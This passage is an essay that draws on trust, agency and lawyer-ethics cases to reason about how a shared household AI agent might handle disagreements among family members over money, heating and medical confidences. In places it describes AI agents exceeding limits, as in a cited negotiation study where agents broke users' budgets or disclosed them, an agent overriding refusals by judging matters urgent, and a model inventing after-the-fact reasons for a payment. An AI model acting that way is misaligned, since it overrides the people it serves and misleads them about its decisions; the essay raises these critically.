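American courts are more protective of the settlor's wishes and may refuse to end a trust if doing so would defeat an important purpose. Agreement among the adults may also not be enough. In a Rhode Island case before Judge Silverstein, trustees sought to end a 1932 trust early with the adult beneficiaries' agreement, and asked the court to bind minors and people not yet born to the settlement. At 15, Mia couldn't give the consent that the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* requires.

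A household agent should not have a trustee's full independence. The savings account belongs to Ana and Ben, and if they both told the agent to spend $11,000 on a vacation, a trustee for the whole family might refuse for the sake of Mia and the roof. An agent that refused would be taking control of their money. A trustee's discretion makes more sense when the people with authority disagree, or when their decision mainly affects someone without authority.

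Ana and Ben could fairly easily supply the missing purpose in a written household agreement. If they wrote that the $10,000 was for emergencies, including urgent repairs, the agent would have a reason to pay for a leaking roof. It would have a reason to keep the money if they wrote that the fund had to cover three months without a salary. For the heating, they might write that nobody's health should suffer and that the agent should otherwise keep the bill down.

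The settlor is harder to replace. Helga is dead, so neither Karl nor Mia can press her to change the terms. But Ana and Ben would be writing rules for their own disputes, and whoever lost the first dispute would want to rewrite the rules. It would help if they agreed on the rules before either knew what they would want, and required both signatures for a change.

Even then, they couldn't settle some things. Helga was free to favor Karl because the money was hers to give away. But Karl's medical confidences don't belong to Ana and Ben, so they can't give Ben a right to them by adding a clause to an agreement. If the agent weighed father's and son's interests impartially, it would already be assuming that Ben has some claim to know about the pills, which Karl denies.

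A family agreement could name Ana's sister to hear complaints and require the agent to send everyone a regular account, as Illinois trustees must do at least once a year. But it can't create a court, so the sister couldn't award Karl damages, and the company could still change the agent's behavior with an update. A law that placed the duty on the company, where Benthall and Shekman put it, would protect the family better. A human trustee who is unsure what to do can also ask a judge, and in the case that CALI reprints, the court appointed a guardian to represent five children whom the decision would affect. The agent has nobody to ask when a payment falls due at two in the morning, so the agreement would also have to specify what the agent should do until somebody wakes up.

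## What courts decided when beneficiaries' interests diverged

A beneficiary who thinks a trustee has favored someone else can sue, so judges have had to decide what "due regard" requires of actual trustees. Judges have mostly accepted unequal results. The trustees who lost had usually ignored a beneficiary, hidden information, taken a side or put their own interests first.

### Unequal results that courts accepted

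In *Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999), the England and Wales Court of Appeal dealt with a pension fund that had a £29.9 million surplus. The fund would lose part of its tax exemption unless its trustees reduced the surplus. In 1993 they allotted £10.9 million to lower employers' contributions, £2.9 million to lower employees' contributions, and £6.6 million to extra pension credit for members who would still be working on 1 April 1994. People who had already retired got only their usual cost-of-living increase.

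Eric Nicholson was due to lose his job on 31 December 1993, after more than 25 years, and so missed the extra credit by three months. In a written explanation to members, the trustees said the fund had lost over 700 contributing members since 1990 and needed employers who could afford to keep their staff. They added that pensioners had already gained from earlier improvements.

The Pensions Ombudsman, who decides complaints about pension schemes, found that the trustees had breached their duty of impartiality. The High Court reversed that finding, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal. According to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 3* (1999), the appeal judges saw the duty as no more than the ordinary duty to use a power fairly and for its proper purpose. Maitland Chambers' *Thomas Edge & Ors v Pensions Ombudsman & Eric Christian George Nicholson* states that the Ombudsman had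 no discretion to set aside a decision the trustees had reached properly.

By that standard, an agent with authority over a household repair budget could spend all of it on a heater for Karl's bedroom, provided it first considered the other three people and had a reason connected with the budget's purpose.

Trustees can favour one party more than they did in *Edge*. When one section of a water-industry pension scheme closed, its trustees returned the entire surplus to the employer, Bristol Water, although the rules allowed them to increase members' benefits instead. The Ombudsman let the decision stand. Fieldfisher's *Trustee refund of pension surplus held to be reasonable* concludes that trustees are safe if they follow the proper process, consider the relevant factors and decide reasonably, even if other trustees might have decided differently.

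Sometimes the settlor has already decided whose interests come first. In *Howard v. Howard* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2007), Leo Howard's trusts paid all their net income to his widow, Marcene, and kept the capital for his own children and grandchildren. The terms put her "support, comfort, companionship, enjoyment and desires" ahead of the rights of those who would inherit. Leo's son Coy wanted the trustee to consider Marcene's own wealth when choosing investments, since she would need less income from the trusts if she was already rich.

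The court refused because other clauses referred to a beneficiary's needs or other resources, which showed that Leo knew how to write such a condition and had left it out here. The trustee had to follow the trial court's instruction to disregard Marcene's personal finances, but nobody had to pay damages. Marcene still had no right to run the trusts, and she conceded that the trustee couldn't eliminate growth entirely.

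If Ana and Ben wrote that Karl's comfort came first in setting the heating, an agent following *Howard* would not add its own exception, for example because Karl could afford an electric blanket. But the wording of a written preference can be unclear. On 28 May 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) sent a case about another family trust back to the trial court for further proceedings on the meaning of "joint lives". It also agreed that Dombrowsky, who had brought the case, had not triggered the trust's in terrorem clause, which penalizes people for contesting the terms. A household agreement should likewise let Mia ask what a rule means without penalty.

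### What trustees had to pay for

In *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank* (1984), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a bank that had neglected a trust's future owners for decades. Alice Sullivan's trust held part interests in three commercial buildings in downtown Providence. Her living descendants received the income, and those still alive in 1991 would receive the capital. The bank did little to modernize the buildings and routinely granted the income beneficiaries' requests for as much income as possible. The interests were worth over $300,000 in 1920 and eventually sold for $185,000.

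Judge Breyer compared the bank to a trustee who overplants a farm, collecting large harvests while ruining the soil. The bank was at fault because it had not been fair to both present and future beneficiaries, so it didn't matter that nobody could have predicted property prices. The bank should have noticed the problem by 1950, when the interests in two of the buildings were worth about $290,000. They later sold for $130,000. The court added 3.6% to the $160,000 difference for each of 32 years, to cover inflation, and the bank owed $345,246.56. It also lost its position as trustee.

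A household agent could make the same mistake without anyone complaining. If it maintained Ana's $10,000 minimum balance every month while the roof leaked, the house would lose value even though the account looked fine.

The trustee in *Matter of Estate of Cooper* (Washington Court of Appeals, 1996) also favored present income, but he received that income himself. De Anne Cooper had left her half of the couple's property in trust, with the income going to her husband, Fermore, for life and the capital then going to their two children. Fermore, who was co-trustee with a bank, kept 87% of the estate's marketable securities in bonds and similar investments. Their value grew by 2.15% a year while inflation averaged 6%.

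Cooper argued that the trust as a whole had outperformed the bank's trust department. It had, largely because he sold shares in a hotel business at a large profit during a bidding war. The court held that this windfall didn't excuse his other decisions, because he couldn't have planned on it and his duty concerned his conduct. He owed $458,333, less a credit of $123,292 for having put too much into the trust earlier. The court also removed him as trustee of his daughter Joyce's half and made him pay part of her legal fees himself.

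He and his son testified that Joyce had once told him to "take care of everything just as you always have". The court didn't accept this as a waiver of her rights. Ben might say something similar to Ana in January, when she sets up the agent. An AI agent has no money of its own to protect, but the person who configures it may. Ben's remark wouldn't give Ana permission to write every later rule in her own favor.

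In the Delaware Supreme Court's *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the trustees' main failure was withholding information from a beneficiary. Henry McNeil Sr. had set up a trust for his wife, Lois, that was worth more than $300 million by the time of the trial. Its terms let the trustees pay his children during her lifetime, but the family thought the children had to wait. One son, Hank, became estranged from the others and kept asking about the trust. A bank serving as trustee rebuffed his lawyer, and a representative of another institutional trustee wrongly told him that he would benefit only later. His siblings learned more through a family holding company.

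The court approved an extra payment to Hank's branch of the family, equal to 7.5% of its share of the trust. The trustees expected to pay each branch 5%, or about $4 million, a year, so the extra payment was worth roughly $6 million. All the trustees gave up a fifth of their commissions for 1987 to 1996, and the bank that had rebuffed Hank's lawyer lost its position.

The trust's terms barred courts from reviewing the trustees' decisions and excused the trustees from liability for anything short of gross negligence or willful wrongdoing. Neither clause protected them, because the duties to inform beneficiaries and to treat them impartially are separate from the duty of care. But the court let the trustees' plan to split the trust into four, one part for each child's family, stand, agreeing that it was a "rational reaction" to the families' different needs.

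Delaware courts reached a similar result in *Graham v. Graham*, where the trustee, David, breached his duty by failing from 1999 to 2017 to tell Sarah that she was a beneficiary. The household equivalent would be an agent that told Ana about every payment and let Ben believe he had no say over the account. Hank's right to know about his own interest doesn't settle whether Ben may know about Karl's pills, which is a question of confidentiality.

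Failing to respond can also be expensive. Wells Lory Hillblom sued Wilmington Trust after his trustee ignored a settlement offer and the claim later settled for about five times as much. Delaware courts held the trustee liable for the difference and for his legal fees. An agent that lets a roofer's offer expire because Ana and Ben disagree has also caused a loss, even though it obeyed neither of them.

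In *Zahnleuter v. Mueller*, the court made Thomas Mueller, a trustee in California, repay $201,164.15 of the trust's money because he had joined a dispute between beneficiaries. He had spent the money on lawyers to defend a trust amendment that would benefit one beneficiary, Amy, and harm another, Katherine. Mueller had also paid Amy $135,000 but withheld $100,000 that he was supposed to give Katherine, citing the golden rule: "He who has the gold rules." *Duty of Impartiality*, a 2023 post on the Cal Estate Planning blog, quotes from the appeal court's opinion.

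Mueller objected that he had no beneficial interest in the trust. According to JD Supra, that was no defense because the case was about whether an amendment was valid, not an attack on the trust itself. Chambliss and Velasquez (2023) write in *Trustee's Obligation to Maintain Impartiality in Trust Litigation* that the boundary between defending a trust and staying neutral is hard to find.

A shared agent will find it difficult too. If Ana and Ben argue about whether they gave Ana the final say in January, the agent should show them both what it recorded at the time. It shouldn't help Ana write her case unless it would do the same for Ben.

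### Who has to prove the harm

In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), the England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled for the bank even though it had managed a family trust poorly. William Nestle had left about £50,000 in trust in 1922. His granddaughter received £269,203 in 1986, but the fund would have had to reach £1 million to keep up with the cost of living. The bank had misunderstood its investment powers for decades without asking a lawyer. Her father, who received income from the fund, had also "bullied" the bank into moving money from shares to government bonds, which paid him free of British income tax.

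She lost because she couldn't prove that a breach had made her poorer. The bonds had also escaped tax on her father's death, so they had helped her as well as him. The bank would have needed £259,953 of taxable investments to leave her as much as £123,700 of these bonds did. Lord Justice Dillon excused one decision that the bank had made for a bad reason, because a good reason for it had existed at the time.

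The courts in *Nestle* and *Cooper* both asked whether the trustee's bad decisions had caused a loss, though their rulings can seem to conflict. The *Nestle* court excused the bank's bad conduct because incompetence didn't by itself show that Miss Nestle had suffered a loss. In *Cooper*, a lucky sale elsewhere didn't cancel the loss, so the court penalized the trustee despite good overall results.

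In *McNeil*, nobody could know whether Hank would have asked for money had he known his rights, or whether the trustees would have paid him. The Delaware Supreme Court resolved these doubts against the trustees because their conduct had created them.

That is the better rule for a household agent because Mia can't work out what the agent would have done if it had considered her, and the company holds most of the evidence. If the agent kept no record, or hid it from her, the missing evidence should count against whoever runs it.

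### Asking a court first

Trustees can avoid many of these risks by asking a court for directions in advance, often called a petition for instructions in the United States. Lord Justice Staughton said in *Nestle* that they should take legal advice first.

The law firm Lester & Hirschberg (2025) contrasts *Zahnleuter* with *Breslin v. Breslin* (2021), in which the trustee did ask the court for instructions. The trust referred to an "exhibit A" that was missing. The trustee found a worksheet in a pocket of the estate-planning binder that named 24 charities, with handwritten notes that looked like percentages. He asked the court whether the worksheet counted instead of deciding for himself, and people with competing interests opposed him. The court sent the parties to mediation, which produced a settlement, and the trustee asked the court to confirm it. The appellate court held that he had fulfilled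 his duties.

A court's approval protects a trustee only on the question the court was asked. The bank in *Dennis* argued that when a court let the trust buy a further 1/32 of one building in 1953, it implicitly approved keeping the quarter the trust already owned. The First Circuit disagreed, because the earlier court had considered whether the purchase was prudent and had not been asked whether keeping the building was fair to the future owners.

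An AI agent could copy the form of a court petition by sending Ana and Ben the same message, giving the balance before and after the deposit and asking whether to pay all of it, half or nothing. It could also state what it will do if neither replies. Following *Dennis*, it shouldn't treat Ana's approval of this payment as permission to ignore her floor next time.

If Ana and Ben send back different answers, though, the agent has only confirmed that they disagree. It can't order them into mediation, and if it picks an answer itself, it lacks the protection a trustee gets from following a court's instructions.

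### How far the cases guide a household agent

The judgments are most useful for showing what to avoid. Even without knowing the ideal temperature, an agent can check whether it has considered everyone affected, tell each member which powers they have, and decline to argue one side's case.

These cases give less support for letting the agent make the final choice, because the judges deferred to choices that somebody had authorized. The trustees in *Edge* had a power to change the scheme's rules with the consent of three quarters of the employers, and they got the consent of all of them. Leo Howard had written down which beneficiary he preferred. Ana and Ben may only have connected an agent to their bank account. Courts can also defer more safely because they can punish a trustee who abuses the power, whereas nobody in the family can punish an AI company that way.

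Almost all these disputes were about money, so a court could measure the harm in money. That is harder when an agent has revealed Mia's health questions. The cases also took a long time. The First Circuit ruled in 1984 on what a bank should have noticed by 1950, and *Nestle* took seven days of oral evidence at trial and eight more days on appeal. No household will go through that over a thermostat setting, so someone in or near the family must be able to review the agent's decisions within days and at almost no cost.

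### A log that someone else could check

That reviewer would need a record. CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform* explains that beneficiaries can hold a trustee accountable only if they know what it had to do and what it did. Lord Justice Staughton refused to believe that the bank in *Nestle* had regularly reviewed its investments before 1959, because reviews would have produced documents and the bank had none to show. In *Edge*, by contrast, the minutes and the letters to members showed the court what the trustees had considered.

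For the roof deposit, an adequate entry might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions in force | Ana, 3 March: keep $10,000, for emergencies. Ben, 20 October: pay the roofer $4,000 on 1 November. |
| Facts checked | The balance is $12,000. No wages arrive before the 1st. The roofer will accept half now. |
| People affected | Ana and Ben own the money. Mia and Karl also live under the roof. |
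| Question sent | The same message to Ana and Ben on 28 October. Ben chose $4,000. Ana didn't reply. |
| Options rejected | $4,000, because it would break Ana's floor. Nothing, because the leak is getting worse. |
| Decision and reason | Pay $2,000, which keeps the floor and secures the roofer. |
| Afterwards | Both told on 1 November. Next review when wages arrive on the 15th. |

The agent should record its reason for a decision before acting on it. A human trustee who gives a reason years later may misremember it, and a language model asked in December why it made a payment in November can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the payment. *Nestle* lets a trustee rely on a good reason that it never considered, but a family deciding whether to keep using an agent needs to know how it actually decides.

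The bank in *Dennis* acted unfairly by agreeing for decades to requests for more income. Agreeing to any one request was unremarkable, so single log entries would not have revealed the problem. The log should therefore also count how often each person's wishes prevailed when they conflicted with someone else's. If an agent has chosen Ana's temperature on 88 of the last 90 nights, Karl should be able to find that out and ask why, even if the agent has a good reason for setting the heating to 19°C tonight.

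## Act only when the members agree

The third position keeps the agent from choosing between Ana's wishes and Ben's, which even a perfect log doesn't prevent. It treats them as co-principals, so the agent acts on a shared matter only if both agree. If they don't, it either leaves things as they are or stops dealing with the subject and tells them to settle it themselves.

### The case for joint consent

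Under this rule the assistant never overrules anyone in the family. Ben may not get his roof deposit, but he will know that his wife refused it, and he can discuss it with her. If the assistant acted as a trustee and refused the deposit itself, he would have to dispute its assessment of his marriage.

The rule also gives the spouses a reason to talk. A ranking that puts Ana first lets her ignore Ben, and appointing a trustee gives each spouse a reason to lobby the trustee. When the agent moves money only with both spouses' approval, each has to persuade the other. Software can easily check this condition by confirming that both spouses have approved the same amount and payee.

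The two earlier positions also depend on both spouses' consent, either to the ranking or to a written purpose. A supporter of joint consent can say that this rule requires that consent directly.

This rule needs a list of shared matters. If everything that affects another person counted as shared, Karl could block the others' choice of dinner. The savings belong on the list because Ana and Ben own them together. Karl would say that his pills don't belong on it. The thermostat affects all four people, but if each of them could veto a change, any disagreement would leave it at its current setting.

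Applied strictly, the rule also weakens instructions that look like safeguards. Ana set the $10,000 floor by herself in March and Ben never agreed to it, so it is no more a joint instruction than his order to pay the roofer. The agent shouldn't pay the roofer, but it also shouldn't enforce the floor. If the couple's mortgage payment would take the balance down to $9,500, the agent shouldn't stop it on Ana's instruction alone.

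### What agency law and bank accounts add

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency exists when one person consents to be represented by another, who consents to the role and remains under the first person's control. Its Section 3.16 covers co-principals. English law also lets co-principals appoint one agent jointly, according to LexisNexis' *Co-principals*.

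An agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants. So on 1 November the agent has to consider what Ana wants now, and her standing rule from March is only evidence of that. But if she repeated the rule last week, the agent can't reasonably believe that she wants $4,000 to leave the account, however sure it is of what Ben wants. These definitions don't include a way to choose between Ana and Ben.

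One spouse's agreement doesn't automatically bind the other, either. Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* summarizes a dispute in which Anthony Botticello leased a property from Walter Stefanovicz with an option to buy it, unaware that Walter owned only half. Walter's wife, Mary, owned the other half and refused the terms. A principal can ratify a deal (approve it afterwards) only with full knowledge of the material circumstances, and receiving the benefits isn't enough. By the same reasoning, even if Ana enjoyed a dry ceiling in December, that wouldn't show she had approved the November payment, particularly if nobody had told her the deposit was non-refundable.

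Some joint bank accounts let either holder withdraw money alone, and others require both to approve. If Ana and Ben have the first kind, Ben can pay the roofer from his phone whatever the agent does, so requiring both to consent before the agent pays restrains only the agent. This doesn't mean Ana has agreed in advance to all of Ben's spending, because the account terms set whose orders the bank may follow, and the couple may have agreed something different between themselves.

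An account that requires both signatures would restrain the spouses too, but both would have to approve every grocery purchase. They could instead keep $10,000 in an account that needs both signatures and $2,000 in one that needs either. Ana's floor would then no longer depend on the agent. Property law has an even stronger version for married couples, called tenancy by the entirety. *And the Two Shall become as One... until the Lawyers are Done* (Collett, 1993) explains that in most jurisdictions neither spouse can divide property held this way without the other.

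### One lawyer for two spouses

Couples who share a lawyer, often to make their wills, raise almost the same problem as couples who share an agent. Sharing a lawyer costs less, which is one reason families use a single lawyer to set up a company (Rollock, *Professional Responsibility and Organization of the Family Business*). The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7 governs the conflicts of interest that can follow, and states adopt their own versions of it.

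The Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* let a lawyer act despite a conflict if four conditions are met. The lawyer must reasonably believe that they can represent each client competently and diligently, and the law must not prohibit the arrangement. Neither client can be bringing a claim against the other in the same proceeding, and each must give informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Clients consent at the start, before anyone knows what the dispute will be, so the lawyer has to describe how things could go wrong. *Conflicts of Interest*, from the National Academy of Elder Law Attorneys, gives an example. A husband and wife have been married for 20 years, each has two children from an earlier marriage, and they want all four children to inherit equally. They may share a lawyer, but the lawyer should prepare a detailed agreement providing that the lawyer will disclose what each spouse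 communicates to the other, and that a conflict between them may force the lawyer to withdraw.

A household agent could do the same during setup, before either spouse connects the bank account, by telling them which payments need both spouses' approval, what it will do if they disagree, and when it will stop helping. Collett criticizes the lawyers' rules for having no default relationship when a couple hasn't chosen one. Most families will click through the setup screens without choosing anything, so the company's default will apply to them.

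A click is also poor evidence of consent. *Dependency and Delegation*, a 1998 article about representing spouses, gives three tests: whether the clients received enough information, whether they consented freely, and whether the lawyer kept them informed as the conflict changed. Ben's consent could pass the first test in January and fail the third by November, when the floor he accepted with a shrug has begun to keep him from paying for a roof.

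It is harder to test whether each member agreed freely. In *The Morality of Choice*, Dolgin considers whether a lawyer can ethically represent a couple when one of them chooses to be subservient to the other. If Ben keeps the peace by approving whatever Ana proposes, the agent will get both approvals every time. Asking each spouse in private has limited value, because when only two people can veto a payment and it doesn't happen, each knows who refused.

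### Stepping back when they fall out

Collett describes a case in which a shared lawyer has to stop. John and Wanda, married for 42 years, made matching wills in 1990 with one lawyer's help. Each left everything to the other and then to their three children. Three years later John visits the lawyer alone. He wants to give $100,000 to a television evangelist's ministry and leave it everything that remains after Wanda's death, and he hasn't told her.

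A lawyer who represents them jointly must tell Wanda and get her consent, or stop acting for John on his estate. John can still change his will; he just has to find another lawyer to do it. Collett thinks this inconvenience matters less than Wanda's interest in not having her own lawyer alter the effect of her plan without her knowledge. The household equivalent would be an agent that, without telling Ben, helped Ana rewrite a budget the two had drawn up together.

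Some conflicts are so serious that consent is not enough. *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023), by the law firm HWG, discusses a lawyer who represented several people together, one of whom had accused another of a crime. HWG argues that no waiver would be sufficient once one client asserts a claim against another. The official comment on Rule 1.7 also warns against representing people together when their relationship has already become antagonistic. If Ana accused Ben of stealing from the joint account, the agent should stop helping either of them with that dispute, even if both asked it to continue.

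But when a lawyer withdraws, each spouse can hire another. The household still has a leaky roof, an electricity bill and a man who needs his pills, so an agent that resigned altogether would do more damage than the quarrel. It should withdraw only from the disputed subject, and send both spouses the same summary with the balance, the roofer's quote and the date the offer expires. Otherwise Ben may assume it is still working on the problem.

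### A lawyer for the family

Some lawyers think that withdrawing abandons a family when it most needs help. The alternative grew out of a phrase Louis Brandeis had used to describe himself, "counsel for the situation." Before he joined the Supreme Court in 1916, critics accused him of acting for people whose interests conflicted. The legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard took up the idea and named his *Lawyer for the Situation* (2004) after it.

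Thomas Shaffer went further and argued that the client should be the family itself. Collett describes his view of the family as an organic community that shapes its members, and more than a contract between two individuals. Shaffer discussed a couple who had the same lawyer draft their wills. As soon as the husband had signed, the wife told the lawyer privately that her will didn't say what she wanted. Under the usual rules, the lawyer might send them to separate lawyers. Shaffer called that "the most irresponsible thing a lawyer could do". A lawyer for the family would press her to tell her husband, so that the family could take her wishes into account.

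After Ana refused the deposit, an agent working this way would ask her what the $10,000 was for, ask Ben why the roof couldn't wait until spring, and try to get them to hear each other's answers. It might learn that Ana was worried about losing her job, which is much more useful to know than just that no agreement was reached.

Collett accepts that a couple may choose a lawyer who puts the family first but objects to making that the norm. Shaffer's model treats marriage as a covenant, whereas American law, with its no-fault divorce, mostly treats it as an arrangement that lasts while both people consent. A lawyer who followed Shaffer's model would impose one view of marriage on couples who don't share it.

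Another difficulty is that the family can't speak for itself, so the agent would have to decide what the family wants. That would give the agent back the choice between Ana and Ben that the family had taken away from it. The agent could also urge Ana to reconsider at breakfast every day, while a lawyer for the family sees the couple only a few times a year. It seems reasonable to keep the part of Shaffer's model in which the agent gets people talking, and to drop the part in which it decides what would be good for them.

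### The roof deposit as a deadlock

Suppose the conversation fails and no wages arrive before the 1st. Ben approves the $4,000 but Ana refuses. Without joint consent, the agent does nothing, and the account still holds $12,000 on the 2nd. Ana gets everything she asked for and Ben gets nothing, just as if the agent had deliberately taken her side.

The result depends on what was already happening when the disagreement began. If Ben had scheduled the transfer with the bank in October and Ana now asked the agent to cancel it, the agent would do nothing and the roofer would get his $4,000. The spouses want the same things in both versions, but whoever made arrangements first gets their way.

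Because the payment needs Ana's consent, she can also ask for something in return, such as the 21:00 bedtime for Mia. Ben can do the same when Ana wants to spend money. But if one of them usually wants to change things and the other is usually content, the content one has more chances to bargain, even though both have the same veto.

A leak changes the situation because doing nothing is then a decision that costs the family money. Suppose a surveyor expects $500 of damage to the ceiling each month. If Ana and Ben argue until May, the delay will have cost them $3,000, and they will still need the roof.

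Trust law makes some allowance for emergencies. The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-7-703. Cotrustees* lets one co-trustee act without the other when prompt action is necessary to avoid injury to the trust property, but only if the other is unavailable because of absence, illness, disqualification or some other temporary incapacity. Under a household rule modeled on this one, the agent could act on Ben's word if water started coming through the ceiling while Ana was under anesthetic. It could not do so if Ana were in the kitchen saying no, because she would still be available.

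This limit is sensible because an agent that could override a refusal whenever it judged a matter urgent would soon judge many matters urgent. The agent can still send both spouses the $500 estimate and look for something smaller that they would both accept. A $600 tarpaulin would keep out most of the water while they argued about the rest, and it would leave $11,400 in the account, comfortably above Ana's floor.

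Ana and Ben could also consent in advance. In January, before the leak, they might agree that the agent can spend up to $1,500 to prevent damage to the house if one of them asks and the other hasn't replied within 12 hours. That would still be joint consent, given before either knew which of them would be asleep.

### Ways to break it

Once asking has failed, every method of breaking a deadlock helps somebody. This is how the usual ones would work for the deposit:

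| Method | What happens to the $4,000 | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are | It stays in the account. | Ana, who likes the present state |
| Prefer the reversible act | It stays, unless waiting would do lasting damage. | Whoever wants the option that is easier to undo |
| Take turns | The spouse whose turn it is decides. | Whoever can choose when to raise the question |
| Draw lots | It goes to the roofer with a probability of one half. | Whoever asks for more, or can ask again |
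| Vote, spouses only | It stays, because one vote each is a tie. | Ana again |
| Vote, whole household | It depends on Karl and Mia. | Whoever has more allies at home |
| Ask a named person | That person decides. | Whoever that person is closer to |

Preferring the reversible act works best when only one option can be undone. If the agent doesn't mention Karl's missed pill today, it can still tell Ben tomorrow, but once Ben knows, the agent can't undo that. If the roof is dry, waiting is also reversible, because the agent can pay the deposit next month. If the roof is leaking, the rule doesn't clearly favor either option, because paying loses the deposit for good and waiting ruins the ceiling.

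Taking turns works well for small decisions that come up often. Ana could have 19°C one week and Ben 20°C the next, and neither would lose much. It works badly for an expensive decision like the roof, because if Ben decides in odd months and Ana in even ones, Ben could time the roofer's invoice to arrive in one of his months. A spouse who uses up a turn on a trivial matter may also have no say in the next expensive decision.

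Drawing lots looks perfectly fair, and for a single decision it gives each spouse the same chance. The trouble starts if the loser can ask again. A payment can't be recalled once the roofer has it, while a refusal lasts only until the next request. If the agent tosses a fair coin each month, the chance that Ben has won at least once after *n* months is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 75% after two months and 87.5% after three. A lottery is fair between them only if the result binds both for some fixed period. It also rewards large demands, because an unreasonable request has the same chance as a modest one.

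The common law required private trustees to act unanimously. The Uniform Trust Code replaced that with majority rule, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 703. Co-trustees* uses its wording, which lets co-trustees who can't reach a unanimous decision act by majority. This is an improvement for three trustees but makes no difference for two, since a majority of two is both. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 36C-7-703. Cotrustees* explicitly requires unanimity when only two are serving.

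Ana and Ben could let Karl and Mia vote too, but Karl and Mia don't own the savings, and Karl is Ben's father. Four voters can also tie. In a vote between 20°C and 21°C, if each person votes for the temperature closer to the one they asked for, Ana and Ben will choose 20°C and Mia and Karl will choose 21°C.

Under West Virginia's statute, if trustees disagree and have no majority, as can happen when there are two, a court may direct them as it considers necessary for the best interest of the trust. The trustees can ask the court to do this, and so can the person who set up the trust, if still living, certain beneficiaries, and any other interested person. A household rule could also let people without a vote ask for a decision. Mia has no vote on the savings, but she should be able to ask for a decision if water is dripping onto her bed.

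Two trust lawyers stress in the ACTEC Foundation's *Resolving Trustee Deadlocks* that going to court is expensive. Trustees who disagree will probably want separate lawyers. The judge may decide the question, add another trustee to break the tie, or appoint a temporary one to make the decision. One of the lawyers, John Moran, warns that bringing in outsiders can go badly. Mary Downie, who works for a trust company, adds that a professional trustee can struggle to judge matters such as whether somebody is addicted, because it doesn't see the person every day.

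That suggests choosing somebody close to the family, such as Ana's sister, though Ben may doubt that she would ever rule against Ana. The family might do better to name different people for different questions. A surveyor could say whether the roof will last until spring, which may be all Ana and Ben disagree about. ACTEC's lawyers advise people to think about likely deadlocks and choose a way to resolve them before one arises, and that advice applies well here too.

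A deadline helps too. If the agent holds the money for seven days and then sends the question to the named person, Ana can no longer win by not replying. She still has the advantage during those seven days, but on most matters an advantage that brief is acceptable.

### An agent for each person

The remaining option is to give each adult a separate agent that acts only for that adult, and have the agents negotiate. Collett sees advantages in the equivalent arrangement among lawyers. A lawyer who represents only one spouse has no divided loyalties and can keep that spouse's confidences without wronging the other. Karl could tell his agent about a skipped pill without the information reaching Ben's agent.

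The main drawback Collett finds is that a wife who plans her estate without knowing her husband's plans can only make choices that don't depend on his. Agents would run into this problem daily. Ana's agent might book a plumber for Saturday morning while Ben's agent arranges for the whole family to be out.

Lawyers have also debated a halfway arrangement, in which one lawyer represents both spouses separately and keeps each one's secrets from the other. A committee of probate lawyers rejected it as "practically unworkable", but withdrew its proposed standard after members objected, and a later version allowed the practice. Collett opposes the arrangement. Two copies of Meta's Muse would be similar, because one company would run an agent for each spouse. Secrets would at least be safer with the copies than with a lawyer, because each Muse runs on its own isolated machine, while a lawyer who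 has heard both spouses can't forget what one of them said.

Negotiation can produce agreements that a yes-or-no vote would miss. Suppose Ben would give up as much as $600 of his own spending money to have the roof done now, and Ana would accept as little as $200 of it to let the balance fall below her floor for a month. Any payment between $200 and $600 would leave both better off than a refusal, but the amount they settle on depends on how well each agent bargains.

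In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters when agents haggle over goods. A buyer agent tried to pay as little as possible for a product, and a seller agent tried to make a profit on it. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Nine models played both roles against one another on 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes), with five budgets for each product and at most 30 rounds of bargaining.

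Zhu and colleagues measured how much money weaker models lose in negotiations, using 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 faced a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. When the seller was the much weaker GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.4%. Weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average than a strong seller, and GPT-3.5 earned 14.13% less. Weak buyers paid only about 2% more than a strong buyer.

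So the disadvantage of having a weak agent depended heavily on the agent's role. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by as much as 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Ana's agent might resemble the seller, because it would be defending something against a request as a seller defends a price, but nobody knows whether the comparison holds.

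Some agents also broke their own users' limits. The over-budget rate was 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 6.25% for GPT-3.5, and between 0.36% and 4.78% for the other seven. Ana's agent would be making the same error if it accepted a balance of $9,000 after she told it never to go below $10,000. Other buyer agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Weaker buyer agents on low budgets were especially likely to keep haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out, so a family that used two agents to end a deadlock could find that they prolonged it.

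These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to a marriage. The experiment was also a zero-sum game between strangers over one price, whereas Ana and Ben both want a sound house and some savings, and can give way on one issue in exchange for another. But the person with the better agent probably still gets the better deal. If Ben pays for a premium subscription and Ana uses a free one, he could come out slightly ahead in dozens of small bargains a year, and neither of them would notice.

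Giving both spouses the same model would remove most of that inequality, but it wouldn't make their positions equal. If the agents fail to agree, the money stays where it is, so Ana's agent can wait. The agents would therefore still tend to reach terms that suited her, at least until the roof began to leak. Separate agents need a rule for failed negotiations as much as a shared agent does, and that rule will also affect the terms they reach when they agree.

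Not everyone in the house can appoint an agent, either. According to the law firm Stimmel Law, a person can authorize an agent only for acts they have the capacity to consent to. Someone whose own contracts wouldn't bind them may still act as an agent for others. So Mia could shop on her parents' behalf, but she couldn't appoint someone to act for her on most important matters. Muse and the family version of CC also wouldn't accept her as a user.

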